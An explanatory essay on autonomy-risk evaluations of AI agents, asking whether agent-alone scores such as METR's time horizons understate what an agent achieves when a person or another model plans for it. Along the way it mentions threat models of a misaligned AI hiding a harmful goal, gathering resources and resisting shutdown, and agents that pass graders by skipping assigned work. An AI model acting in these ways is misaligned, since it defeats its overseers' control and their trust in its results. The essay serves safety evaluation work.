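# When a Person or Another Model Plans and the AI Executes: A Possible Gap in Autonomy-Risk Evaluations

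## What autonomy evaluations test and where planning comes in

An autonomy evaluation tests how much an AI agent can accomplish without human help. AI developers and outside organisations run these evaluations on new models to judge whether they have become capable enough to be dangerous. The evaluator usually gives one agent a task, does not intervene, and scores the finished work. In ordinary use, though, a person often plans the agent's steps, and sometimes another model does. An agent that is poor at planning but good at carrying out a plan could fail the evaluation and still achieve a great deal when a person or another model plans for it. Whether this is a gap in how developers assess risk is an open question.

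### Agents, scaffolds and tests

A language model takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (a command line, a web browser, a place to keep notes) and returns the output of each action to it, repeating this until the model stops or the budget runs out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" only for the part that chooses the next action, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) counts the model and the scaffold together. The wider definition suits a test better because the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold.

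Kwa and Ziegler's paper came out of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an outside evaluator that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's tests begin with elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability. They choose a scaffold and fix failures that have little to do with ability, using a small practice set of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent then makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each attempt has limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Software can score the results automatically, and reviewers check for cheating.

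METR also pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, generally from the same instructions, and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. A long horizon means that the agent can do hard tasks, not that it runs for that long, since agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so something besides length decided many of the outcomes. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with each tenfold increase in human time. Fithian (2026),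 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours.

Developers care about such results because they have tied decisions to them through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic considered two dangers under the heading of autonomy. One was that a misaligned system with wide access to sensitive assets might pursue a harmful goal while hiding what it was doing. That could lead to loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop or correct. METR examined GPT-5 for the same danger before the model's release, according to its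 *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Anthropic's other concern was a system that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI. Using AI to speed up AI research and development is called AI R&D acceleration. Under some economic models, it could compress many years of progress into months, and this worry motivated METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for this concern. It saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

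Misuse is a separate risk, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Anthropic guards against it partly by blocking requests, which is why it sells a version of the same model, Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter filters on biology and cybersecurity.

### Planning, execution and knowledge

Suppose a research group has a script that trains a small language model in ten hours, and the group wants an equally accurate model in under five. Real autonomy evaluations include tasks roughly like this. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists one task on training a language model and another on kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip.

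A competent engineer would start by measuring where the ten hours go. Say the chip sits idle for four of them, waiting for data from disk, while a kernel that looks inefficient takes 18 minutes. The engineer fixes the data loading, which cuts the run to six hours, then switches the arithmetic to a less precise number format, which cuts it to four. After each change, the engineer trains for a while to check that accuracy has held, because it is hard to tell which of two simultaneous changes caused a drop in accuracy.

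Planning is choosing those steps and their order. Execution is carrying them out: writing the new data loader, changing the number format, and running the checks without mistakes. Both draw on knowledge, such as how to read the output of a profiler (a tool that records where a program spends its time) and that low precision can make training unstable. These definitions follow the formal ones in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025).

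Suppose an agent skips the measurement and works on the clumsy kernel first. Even if it cuts the kernel's running time to zero, the run still takes 9 hours and 42 minutes, and the evaluator records a failure. Another agent correctly starts with the data loader but introduces a bug that feeds the model the same few examples repeatedly. Accuracy collapses, and the evaluator again records a failure. The difference between these agents matters a lot for judging risk, because three lines of advice at the start would probably let the first agent succeed but wouldn't prevent the second agent's bug.

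A pass-or-fail score does not show whether an agent failed at planning or at execution. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. But an agent can fail at a long series of actions either by choosing the wrong next step or by carrying out the right one badly. Some weaknesses are clearly in execution, such as misreading the screen, which a better plan would not fix. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks, and gave poor perception as one cause. In most cases, an evaluator has to read the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, to find out what went wrong.

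### Who plans and who executes

The planner decides which steps to take and in what order, and the executor is the model that carries them out. The planner can be a person, the executor itself or another model. Four arrangements are possible for the training script.

**The agent plans and executes.** It receives the script and the five-hour target, then decides everything else, including whether to measure anything before it starts editing. Autonomy evaluations use this arrangement, and the agent-alone score is how well one agent does on one task without further help.

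**A person plans and the agent executes.** The engineer looks at the profile and writes "fix the data loading, then lower the precision, and check accuracy after each change". The agent writes and runs the code. The engineer might spend ten minutes on this and get back work that would have taken a day. A score from testing the agent alone does not cover this case. If the agent tried to optimize the wrong kernel in that test, its score is low regardless of how well it would have followed the engineer's note.

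**One model plans and another executes.** A strong, expensive model might read the profile and write out the steps, leaving the edits to a cheaper one. Chen and colleagues describe one such system, Plan-and-Act, in which the planner and executor were trained separately for web tasks. Whether an agent-alone score covers this setup depends on what the evaluator counts as the agent. If both models are inside the scaffold, the evaluator can score the pair as one agent. The score then applies only to that pair, since the same executor might do better or worse with another planner.

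**The agent plans and a person executes.** The model reads the profile and recommends changes, and the engineer types them in. This is a little odd for software but natural for work that needs hands, such as laboratory work. The agent-alone score misses this case as well, because the person carries out the plan. METR's 2024 protocol for autonomy evaluations leaves harm from a model's advice to separate tests. Those tests usually measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran uplift trials on biological and chemical weapons. In a related exercise, it paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise defences against engineered pathogens, to see whether such teams could match world-leading specialists.

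A composite system has a separate planner and executor, such as an engineer and the agent they direct, or two models that divide the work.

### Instructions are partial plans

There are no sharp boundaries between these arrangements, because setting a task always involves some planning. "Make our research go faster" leaves nearly everything open. "Get this script under five hours at the same accuracy" helps the agent much more, because someone has already picked the script out of everything that slows the group down and decided what counts as success. If the agent is also told "the chip is waiting for data", it has the most valuable part of the plan before it begins.

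METR's tasks resemble the middle version. They are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that software can check. METR cautions that most jobs are not like this and that agents did worse on messier tasks. So even when an agent works alone, its score depends on some planning that a person did in advance when writing the task. The agent has to plan whatever the instructions leave out, so two evaluators who describe the same project in different detail would be testing different amounts of planning.

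Evaluators therefore need a rule about how much they may tell the agent. METR (2024), in its guidelines on elicitation, separates help that would be useful on every task from help specific to one. If an agent fails because it does not know the date or how its tools work, the evaluator may add that information to the prompt, and a scaffold may remind the agent to check its answers before submitting them. But if the agent fails because it lacks a task-specific hint, that is a real failure, and the evaluator lets it stand in the final test. For the training script, the evaluator could tell the agent "check your work" but not "the chip is waiting for data." METR offered these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation. The rule lets people make any general improvement to the agent, but it does not let them give the agent a plan, because a plan is help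 with a specific task.

Help also varies in how often it comes. The engineer may write all three steps at the start and then leave. But once the data loader works, something else is the slowest part of the run, and the old measurements are out of date. An engineer who comes back after each step can use new measurements to plan the next one. They can also notice that the new loader is repeating examples, though catching mistakes in execution goes beyond planning. At the extreme, the engineer dictates every edit and the agent does little more than type them.

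Designers of agents face the same choice when a model does the planning. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a complete plan in advance works well in predictable environments, and that planning along the way is better in uncertain ones. They cite an experiment in which agents used tools to work with data. Agents that made a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned afresh at every step, and used a third to a half as many tokens. A person directing an agent would save working time instead of tokens. "A person planned it" can thus describe ten minutes of help or a full day, and a test result for a composite system means little unless the evaluator reports how much help the person gave.

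### The question and three views

The agent-alone score is evidence of what an agent can do with only the task author's instructions. It is unclear whether developers can safely base capability thresholds on this score, because weak planning may hold down the scores of agents that would be dangerous as part of a composite system. The answer depends largely on how much a supplied plan improves the result and how much human work the plan takes. It also depends on whether a human planner changes the kind of risk, and whether anyone can measure the planner and agent together well enough to base a threshold on the result.

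One view is that evaluators should keep testing the agent alone, because autonomy evaluations exist to detect AI systems that can do serious harm without people being the bottleneck. Another is that the agent-alone score understates the risk, because a person or a second model may be able to supply the missing plan with little effort. A third is that evaluators should base thresholds on what people and AI achieve together, such as AI R&D acceleration inside a company, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set out to assess.

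## The case for testing the agent alone

The fullest argument for testing the agent alone is in an example protocol that METR published in March 2024. The protocol targets AI systems that can do serious harm from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck", so the time and skill of the people around them would no longer limit the damage.

People can still be involved. A thief might steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and prompt the model to do something destructive. The agent might also hire or manipulate people. In both cases the agent decides what happens next, and if it needs human skills, it has to obtain them itself. By contrast, when an engineer tells an agent to fix the data loading in a training script, the agent depends on help that it did not arrange.

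METR said that the protocol would miss other serious risks, such as harm from a model's advice or from a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers. So it did not intend a low score to show that a model was safe in general. METR started with autonomy because its impression at the time was that the first dangerous autonomous models would be fairly general, at least in work done through language and a computer. If that is right, agents that execute far better than they plan should be uncommon.

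### From success rates to a time horizon

The 2024 protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level L holds tasks of between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so each level covers tasks about four times as long as the level below. The evaluator runs the agent on every task, averages its success rate within each level, and adds up the averages. METR illustrated the method with invented agents, including this one:

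| Level | Human time | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick coding question | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Work out the formula inside a black-box function | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine learning paper | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
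| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

The success rates add up to a total level, L, of 3.34. The horizon in hours is H = 4^L / 60, which gives about 1.7 hours, or 103 minutes.

The sum gives the right horizon for an agent that completes everything in levels 0 to 2 and nothing harder, because its L is 3 and 4^3 is 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. Real agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, and these cancel out in the formula. Raising the score in any level by half a point doubles the horizon, because 4^0.5 is 2.

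METR conceded that human time is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model. The formula also treats every fourfold increase in time as an equal step, an assumption Fithian later questioned in a reanalysis.

An agent's success rates across the levels can also cast doubt on its horizon. Another of METR's invented agents completes only 70% of the tasks that take several minutes but 20% of those that take a month. Its calculated horizon is 2.8 hours, and METR advised evaluators to assume that this number was misleading. An agent that is weak only at planning would probably not trigger this check, because it would do well on short tasks, where there is little to plan, and worse on long ones, much like the agent in the table.

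To turn a horizon into a decision, a developer has to choose how much risk to accept, estimate what an agent with that score could do, and adjust the score for gains that might come later, such as better elicitation. METR did not yet have a mapping from scores to safeguards that it could defend, but it offered a bound that it called very conservative. If a model's horizon was under one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using or releasing the model, or scaling it up by as much as four times, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. One hour corresponds to an L of about 2.95, which is roughly the score of an agent that completes everything in levels 0 to 2 and nothing else.

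That was the practice in 2024, but METR now fits a curve instead of adding up levels, and reports horizons at 80% success as well as 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on much longer tasks and on some that call for judgement.

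All leading models now exceed the one-hour bound. The two ways of calculating a horizon differ, so comparisons are rough, but GPT-5 was past two hours in 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was about 12 hours a few months later.

### Which failures evaluators repair

The score also depends on what evaluators do when an agent fails. METR's elicitation guidelines, which accompany the protocol, are meant to produce a score that reflects what someone else could get out of the model with moderate effort, since users will try many prompts and a thief could retrain the model. After working through the main causes of failure on the practice set, evaluators run the agent on the test set, read the transcript of every run that fell short, and sort the failures into three types.

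**Spurious failures** have little to do with the agent's ability. Examples include the agent refusing on ethical grounds or a bug in the scaffold cutting off its instructions. When the fault is in the agent's behaviour, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and the same correction should work on nearly all other tasks. The evaluator repairs spurious failures even during the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

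**Real failures** have no obvious fix. They occur when the agent misunderstands a technical concept, forgets its goal, or lacks a fact or hint that only this task requires. Evaluators try to reduce such failures on the practice set, but they normally count those that occur in the test.

**Tradeoffs** are failures whose fix would help on this task but might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would make it careless on other tasks. The evaluator can either patch a tradeoff as if it were a spurious failure, or work on it during practice and count whatever remains against the agent.

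Planning errors fall under all three headings. Suppose the agent with the slow training script stops to ask which part to speed up. METR classes asking a person for clarification as a spurious failure, so the evaluator would tell the agent that nobody will answer and let it continue. If the agent knows what the problem is but spends too long on an unpromising fix, that is a tradeoff failure, and the evaluator may step in. If it never works out that the chip is waiting for data, the failure is real and still counts.

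A general habit such as "measure before you change anything" is harder to classify. It would help with most attempts to speed up code but not with building a phishing site, which is also one of METR's tasks, so it is probably a tradeoff.

A plan is mostly task-specific help, so evaluators don't count what the agent could do with one. The rules also focus evaluators on independence, so they treat writing instructions for a person to follow, or waiting for approval, as faults to remove, even though a model with these habits might work well in a composite system.

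However, METR's step-by-step instructions let evaluators decide during practice to patch over a particular failure, even a real one, and then do the same in the test. An evaluator could use this latitude to give the agent some help with planning and still count the result. METR guarded mainly against the opposite abuse, warning evaluators not to use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the score. It also acknowledged that misclassified failures could raise or lower the result, and that finding and correcting failures during the test might take a lot of labour.

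### Copies and speed

An agent that needs no person can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. METR asked, as an open question in its protocol, what hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents might do once they had become hard to shut down. Agents also work faster than people. Needing a human planner takes away much of the advantage in both numbers and speed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ten-minute plan lets an agent do a job that would take an engineer a full day. One engineer can write 48 such plans in eight hours. If 200,000 agents each finish three jobs a day, they need 600,000 plans a day, which would take 12,500 skilled planners to write. A criminal group is unlikely to have that many. An agent acting against its operators could not count on being given even one plan. It could look for help online or recruit it, but the protocol counts help that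 the agent obtains for itself.

Long projects make the dependence worse. Most of METR's 2024 tasks were routine things an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist shutdown. METR pointed out that an agent with a 10% success rate on them would almost never get through a chain of dozens. Even at 90% per task, an agent would complete a chain of 24 only about 8% of the time. A person could keep the agent on track by catching each mistake, but someone would have to watch every chain.

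This is a good reason to care about autonomy when the harm requires huge numbers of agents, but a much weaker one when a few plans are enough or when one plan fits many cases. A thousand agents can use the same instructions for breaking into a common type of server without any extra planning.

The case for testing the agent alone is weaker still for AI R&D acceleration, because an AI company already employs the people who would write the plans. If each of them could get 48 days of work done in one day, people would still be the bottleneck, but research might move far faster. METR raised part of this problem in 2024, when it listed as unresolved whether an AI system would need to automate all of AI research to double the pace of progress or whether certain narrow abilities would be enough.

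When the planner is another model, the fact that the agent can be copied is no reason to test it alone, because the planner can be copied too. METR's guidelines call for the best available scaffold, so if a second model improves the agent's plans, it belongs in the scaffold. But the evaluator can't include some planners, such as a competitor's unreleased model or one that does not exist yet.

### Results that others can check

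A developer that promises to act when a model reaches a threshold needs to say in advance how it will measure the model. METR wanted a test that evaluators could specify ahead of time and score mostly objectively, that outsiders could audit, and that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars. It worried in part that developers under commercial pressure might adjust a flexible test until it produced a convenient result.

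A human planner adds this kind of flexibility. Someone who uses one model for a while learns to work around its weaknesses, so the test becomes tailored to that model. If another person takes over next year, the same model may get a different score.

Measures of what people and AI do together can also be hard to check because much of the evidence is internal to companies. When METR assessed AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic in late 2026, it could share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR publishes its analysis code and raw data for time horizons.

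Outsiders have used them. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

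So the agent-alone score is better for showing how fast models are improving than for showing whether one of them has crossed a threshold. The problem is worst for the most capable models, since few tasks are hard enough to challenge them. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, it could not have known from that result which side the model was on. In 2024, METR advised rerunning the tasks in such a case until the whole interval lay below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. But more runs won't help much if the underlying problem is a shortage of long tasks.

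Automatic scoring makes results easy to repeat, but it can also make an agent look more capable than it is. In a March 2026 note, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. An agent-alone score can therefore overstate how useful an agent is by itself and still understate what it could do with guidance.

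### When the helper knows the answer

Expert help could make almost any model look capable. If an engineer dictates every edit to a training script, even a weak model will finish the task, and the score will mostly reflect the engineer's skill. A developer that based its threshold on such scores might restrict models that add very little.

That is a good argument against unlimited help, but evaluators could limit the help. They could give every model the same three-line plan and no further help, so differences between the scores would come from the models. They could also give people a fixed amount of time with each model, as in the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

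However, even a short plan can reveal a lot about the solution. "The chip is waiting for data" takes seconds to write because somebody has already found the problem. People who write hints for test tasks have usually seen a solution, whereas a person planning a new cyberattack or an original research project has not. A test that supplies plans could therefore exaggerate how much a real planner would contribute.

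METR's choice of long tasks strengthens this point. It does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A planner who hadn't seen the solution would have to keep coming back, which would use up some of the human time the plan was supposed to save. This is a weaker defence of the agent-alone score on tasks where one early decision largely determines the outcome, as with the training script.

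### Whether a safety margin could cover supplied plans

A defender of the agent-alone score can accept that plans help and still keep the test as it is. The developer would set its threshold low enough to leave room for whatever a planner might add, and nobody would have to standardise human help or find planners for every test. This would fit METR's protocol, under which developers should adjust the measured score for scaling, elicitation "or other factors". Under METR's elicitation guidelines, evaluators should also declare that any margin they use is large enough to cover more elicitation, scale and time.

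The 2024 formula can be used to estimate the size of the margin. Suppose a supplied plan would raise the success rate of the agent in the table from 0.5 to 0.8 on tasks of one to four hours, and from 0.1 to 0.5 on day-long tasks. Its L would rise by 0.7 and its horizon from 1.7 hours to about 4.5, so the margin would have to be a factor of 2.6. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models working alone would make up the difference in about five months. On these assumptions, leaving out the plan would delay the warning by about five months, which is serious but not hopeless.

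But those success rates are made up, and the right margin would differ between agents. An agent that plans badly but executes well might gain far more than a factor of 2.6 from a better plan, while one that keeps introducing bugs might gain nothing. Both could get the same score when tested alone, so a single margin would be too small for the first or needlessly strict for the second. Reading transcripts would help distinguish them, but it would not show how the first agent would have done with a better plan.

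Large safety margins were also easier to apply in 2024, when a model's horizon was a few minutes. A developer could multiply that by ten and still be under the one-hour bound. For a model like Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, a cautious developer would take the top of the confidence interval, 66 hours, and multiply it by 2.6 to allow for a planner, giving about 170 hours. With a margin that large, most thresholds would restrict nearly every leading model. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to measure how much a plan adds, which requires running at least some agents both with and without one.

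## The case that testing the agent alone understates risk

A low agent-alone score is reassuring only if nobody can raise it cheaply. The argument that somebody often can runs as follows:

1. Many tasks need both a good plan and good execution.
2. A model can be much better at one than at the other.
3. A person or another model can often supply the weaker part.
4. So an agent-alone score can sit far below what the same agent achieves in a composite system.

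Few people would deny that long tasks need both planning and execution, and the conclusion is only that the score from testing an agent alone *can* be far too low. People disagree about how uneven models are across the two skills and how easily someone can make up for the weaker one.

There is some evidence that agents' planning and execution abilities are uneven. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats choosing a suitable plan and executing it faithfully as distinct capabilities, because an agent may depart from its plan or may faithfully follow one that does not suit the task. In the system it proposes, the model first declares how it will plan, for example by fixing the steps in advance or by searching among alternatives, and an executor suited to that kind of plan takes over. This software closed much of the gap between what agents declared and what they did. It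 left a weakness in planning, since the models still did not reliably choose the strongest way to plan, although that choice is only a small part of planning.

Failed runs show more directly where agents go wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 24 runs, the mistake arose while an agent was choosing or revising a plan, and in 34 while an agent was carrying out an action. The rest arose at other points, such as when agents divided up the work or interpreted a result. Planning errors were therefore common in this sample, but most failures began with other kinds of mistakes.

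### A worked example

Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. The agent finds a sound plan 10% of the time, and with a sound plan it carries out each step correctly 97.5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

Working alone, the agent has to find the plan and then get through all 20 steps:

0.10 × 0.975^20 ≈ 0.06

The agent succeeds about 6% of the time when tested alone. If a person supplies a sound plan, the 0.10 factor no longer applies and the success rate rises to 0.975^20, or about 60%.

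The planner might also check the work. Suppose the planner divides the 20 steps into four stages of five, checks the result of each stage, and lets the agent redo a failed stage once. The agent completes a stage on the first attempt about 88% of the time (0.975^5), so it fails about 12% of the time and fails twice in a row about 1.4% of the time. Each stage therefore succeeds about 98.6% of the time, and all four succeed about 94% of the time.

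Most of the gain comes from the plan. If the planner checked the execution but left the agent to find its own plan, the success rate would rise only from 6% to 9%, because the agent's plan would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

Another agent always plans soundly but carries out each step correctly only 87% of the time. It also scores about 6% alone (0.87^20), but giving it a plan would not raise its score. An evaluator who saw only the two scores could not tell which agent could succeed ten times as often with a planner's help.

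### What the example assumes

Multiplying the steps together assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of failing at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the same idea as a constant hazard rate. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The agent in the example has a half-life of about 27 steps, meaning that it has about a 50% chance of completing that many without failing. The essay calls the evidence for a constant rate only suggestive and recommends the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

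If errors are not independent, the chance of completing all 20 steps could be very different. With an average success rate of 97.5% per step, it could be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 97.5%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs. The 60% in the example is near the bottom of this range, so clustered errors would probably make the agent with a plan look better.

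If each of two steps fails with probability ε, the chance that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the failures, so a positive covariance makes success more likely than if the errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) mistakenly argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail faster than the independent model predicts.

The best data here also suggest that success rates on single subtasks underestimate success on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks that required calls to software services. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks gave a predicted completion rate of 41% for the longest chains, but the models completed 74%. Some of this gap may come from the grading, which did not check every subtask in a chain. Successful runs on the longest chains needed a median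 of only 14 calls, so agents could evidently skip some of the assigned work.

Clustering also makes retries less useful. If the agent failed a stage because it doesn't understand a tool, it will probably fail again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. The planner then has to change the instructions, which takes more thought than retrying.

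Checking is imperfect too. The table shows how the 94% changes when the planner's help is worse than the example assumes.

| Change to the example | Success with a plan and checks |
|---|---|
| No change | 94% |
| The planner notices only half of the failed stages | 76% |
| A retried stage succeeds half the time, not 88% | 78% |
| Both of these | 69% |
| Retries never work | 60% |
| The supplied plan is sound only half the time | 47% |

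Even the lowest of these is nearly eight times the agent-alone score. The result depends most on whether the planner knows what to do. The example assumes the planner does, but a person attempting something new often wouldn't.

A person with the relevant knowledge might catch many mistakes that agents miss. In 72% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But such evidence is easier to find for someone searching the log after a failure than for a planner watching the run in progress.

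### When the gap vanishes

A plan helps little if the agent cannot carry it out. At 80% reliability per step, the agent in the example would succeed 0.1% of the time alone and 1.2% with a plan, which is ten times as often but still close to zero. With unlimited retries, even this agent could in principle succeed, using about three attempts per stage, but only if the planner spotted every failure and the agent did not keep making the same mistake.

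Execution was the main obstacle for the three small, cheap models that *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested on live websites. Even with plans based on experts' annotations, the best model completed only 36% of the tasks and the worst 17%. About a third of the best model's actions changed nothing on the page. A low score for such an agent is therefore a roughly accurate measure of what it can do, even when someone else plans.

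The gap can also disappear when nobody can write the plan in advance. Chen and colleagues report that plans written before an agent has tried anything often violate constraints that become apparent only once the work begins. In tests by Aghzal and colleagues, agents did substantially better after a round of exploring the site and replanning, although their new plans were less similar to the human ones.

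Suppose that a sound plan in the worked example requires a good choice at the start of each of the four stages, and that the agent makes each choice correctly 56% of the time, which gives the same 10% chance of a sound plan overall. If a person can plan only the first stage before the work starts, success rises from 6% to 11%. To reach 60%, they have to come back before every later stage, see what has happened and write new instructions. If each of the 20 steps depends on the result of the one before, they have to come back 19 times. The composite system can still do the task, but the agent no longer saves much of the person's time.

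Better planning by the model also narrows the gap. An agent that finds a sound plan 90% of the time and carries out sound plans successfully 60% of the time would succeed 54% of the time alone and 60% with help, so the understatement may be temporary for any given kind of task.

Repetition can sometimes replace a planner. If the agent that scores 6% can start over with a fresh plan each time, it has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. METR averages an agent's attempts, so its success rates don't show this. But repetition helps only if success is easy to recognise, failures have few consequences, and the agent doesn't keep choosing the same bad plan. A failed attempt to break into a network, for example, may alert the people defending it.

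### Proposals to test people and AI together

Several researchers have argued that evaluators should test people and AI as a team, mostly for reasons that have little to do with autonomy risk. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. They think that tests without people steer developers towards replacing workers instead of helping them. Joint tests can directly measure whether a model is helpful and whether people can understand what it does. They can also be harder and more realistic, which matters because models soon reach top scores on many ordinary benchmarks.

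The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, uses a formula from economics, Y = f(K, L), for the team's performance. K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The agent-alone score is f(K, 0), which covers only the case of no human time. The page recommends also reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds. The more steeply performance rises with the first few minutes, the more the agent-alone score understates what the pair can do.

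Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, share the worry about replacing workers and add that solo benchmarks neglect social abilities, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. They discuss risk only briefly. They point out that tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or spread misinformation already test a person and a model together, and say of such cases, "Focusing on the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks." They offer no measurements to support this, and their examples concern misuse, where evaluators already test for uplift.

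Kulveit and colleagues would also keep standalone tests as a cheap first screen, followed by trials with simulated users and then, for systems close to release, trials with real people. The obvious objection is that recruiting people is much slower than running a benchmark. They answer that researchers could share testing platforms, recruit through crowdsourcing, and use AI models to imitate users in early rounds. They concede that simulated users probably miss much of people's fatigue, bias and variety.

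The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* applies the argument to developers' safety frameworks. It compares an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives "a simple approval". A threshold based on autonomy would rank the first as more dangerous, although the risks are similar. METR's 2024 protocol already covers this example, since evaluators fix an agent's habit of waiting for approval. The argument is stronger for agents whose users do the long-term planning, which evaluators normally don't supply. The essay proposes "assisted evaluations", in which a user gradually becomes more involved until the agent passes.

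Testing the pair would not always give a higher or more worrying result. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which making an AI system more accurate on its own could reduce the value of the human-AI team, because people struggled to predict what a more complex model would do. *RealCLI* (2026) scored 33 agent configurations on execution and collaboration using the same command-line tasks, and found that models with similar success rates could collaborate differently. So evaluators cannot estimate what a team would achieve by adding a fixed bonus to the agent-alone score.

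Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *CentaurEval*, a working benchmark of this kind for programming. They recruited 45 students and recent graduates. Each did two tasks alone and two with a coding assistant, with an hour per task. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with AI solved 31.11%.

The researchers designed the tasks to produce something like the rise from under 1% to 31%, keeping a type of task only if leading models almost always failed it. They also note that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. Their models date from mid-2025, so current ones might well solve many of the tasks unaided. The result shows that a large gap between an agent's success rate alone and with a person is possible, but not that it is common. It also suggests that repeated attempts are no substitute for a person on such tasks, since giving the best model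 ten tries raised its rate to only 3.11%.

About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, so the AI contributed to the planning as well as the execution. Some of the gain therefore came from the model's ideas, which the agent had not turned into a finished solution when it worked alone.

### Whether the instructions already supply the plan

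A defender of agent-alone tests can object that the agent never works entirely alone, since whoever wrote the task has already done some of the planning. Luo and colleagues make the related criticism that most benchmarks start from a perfectly defined problem and leave out the work of defining it.

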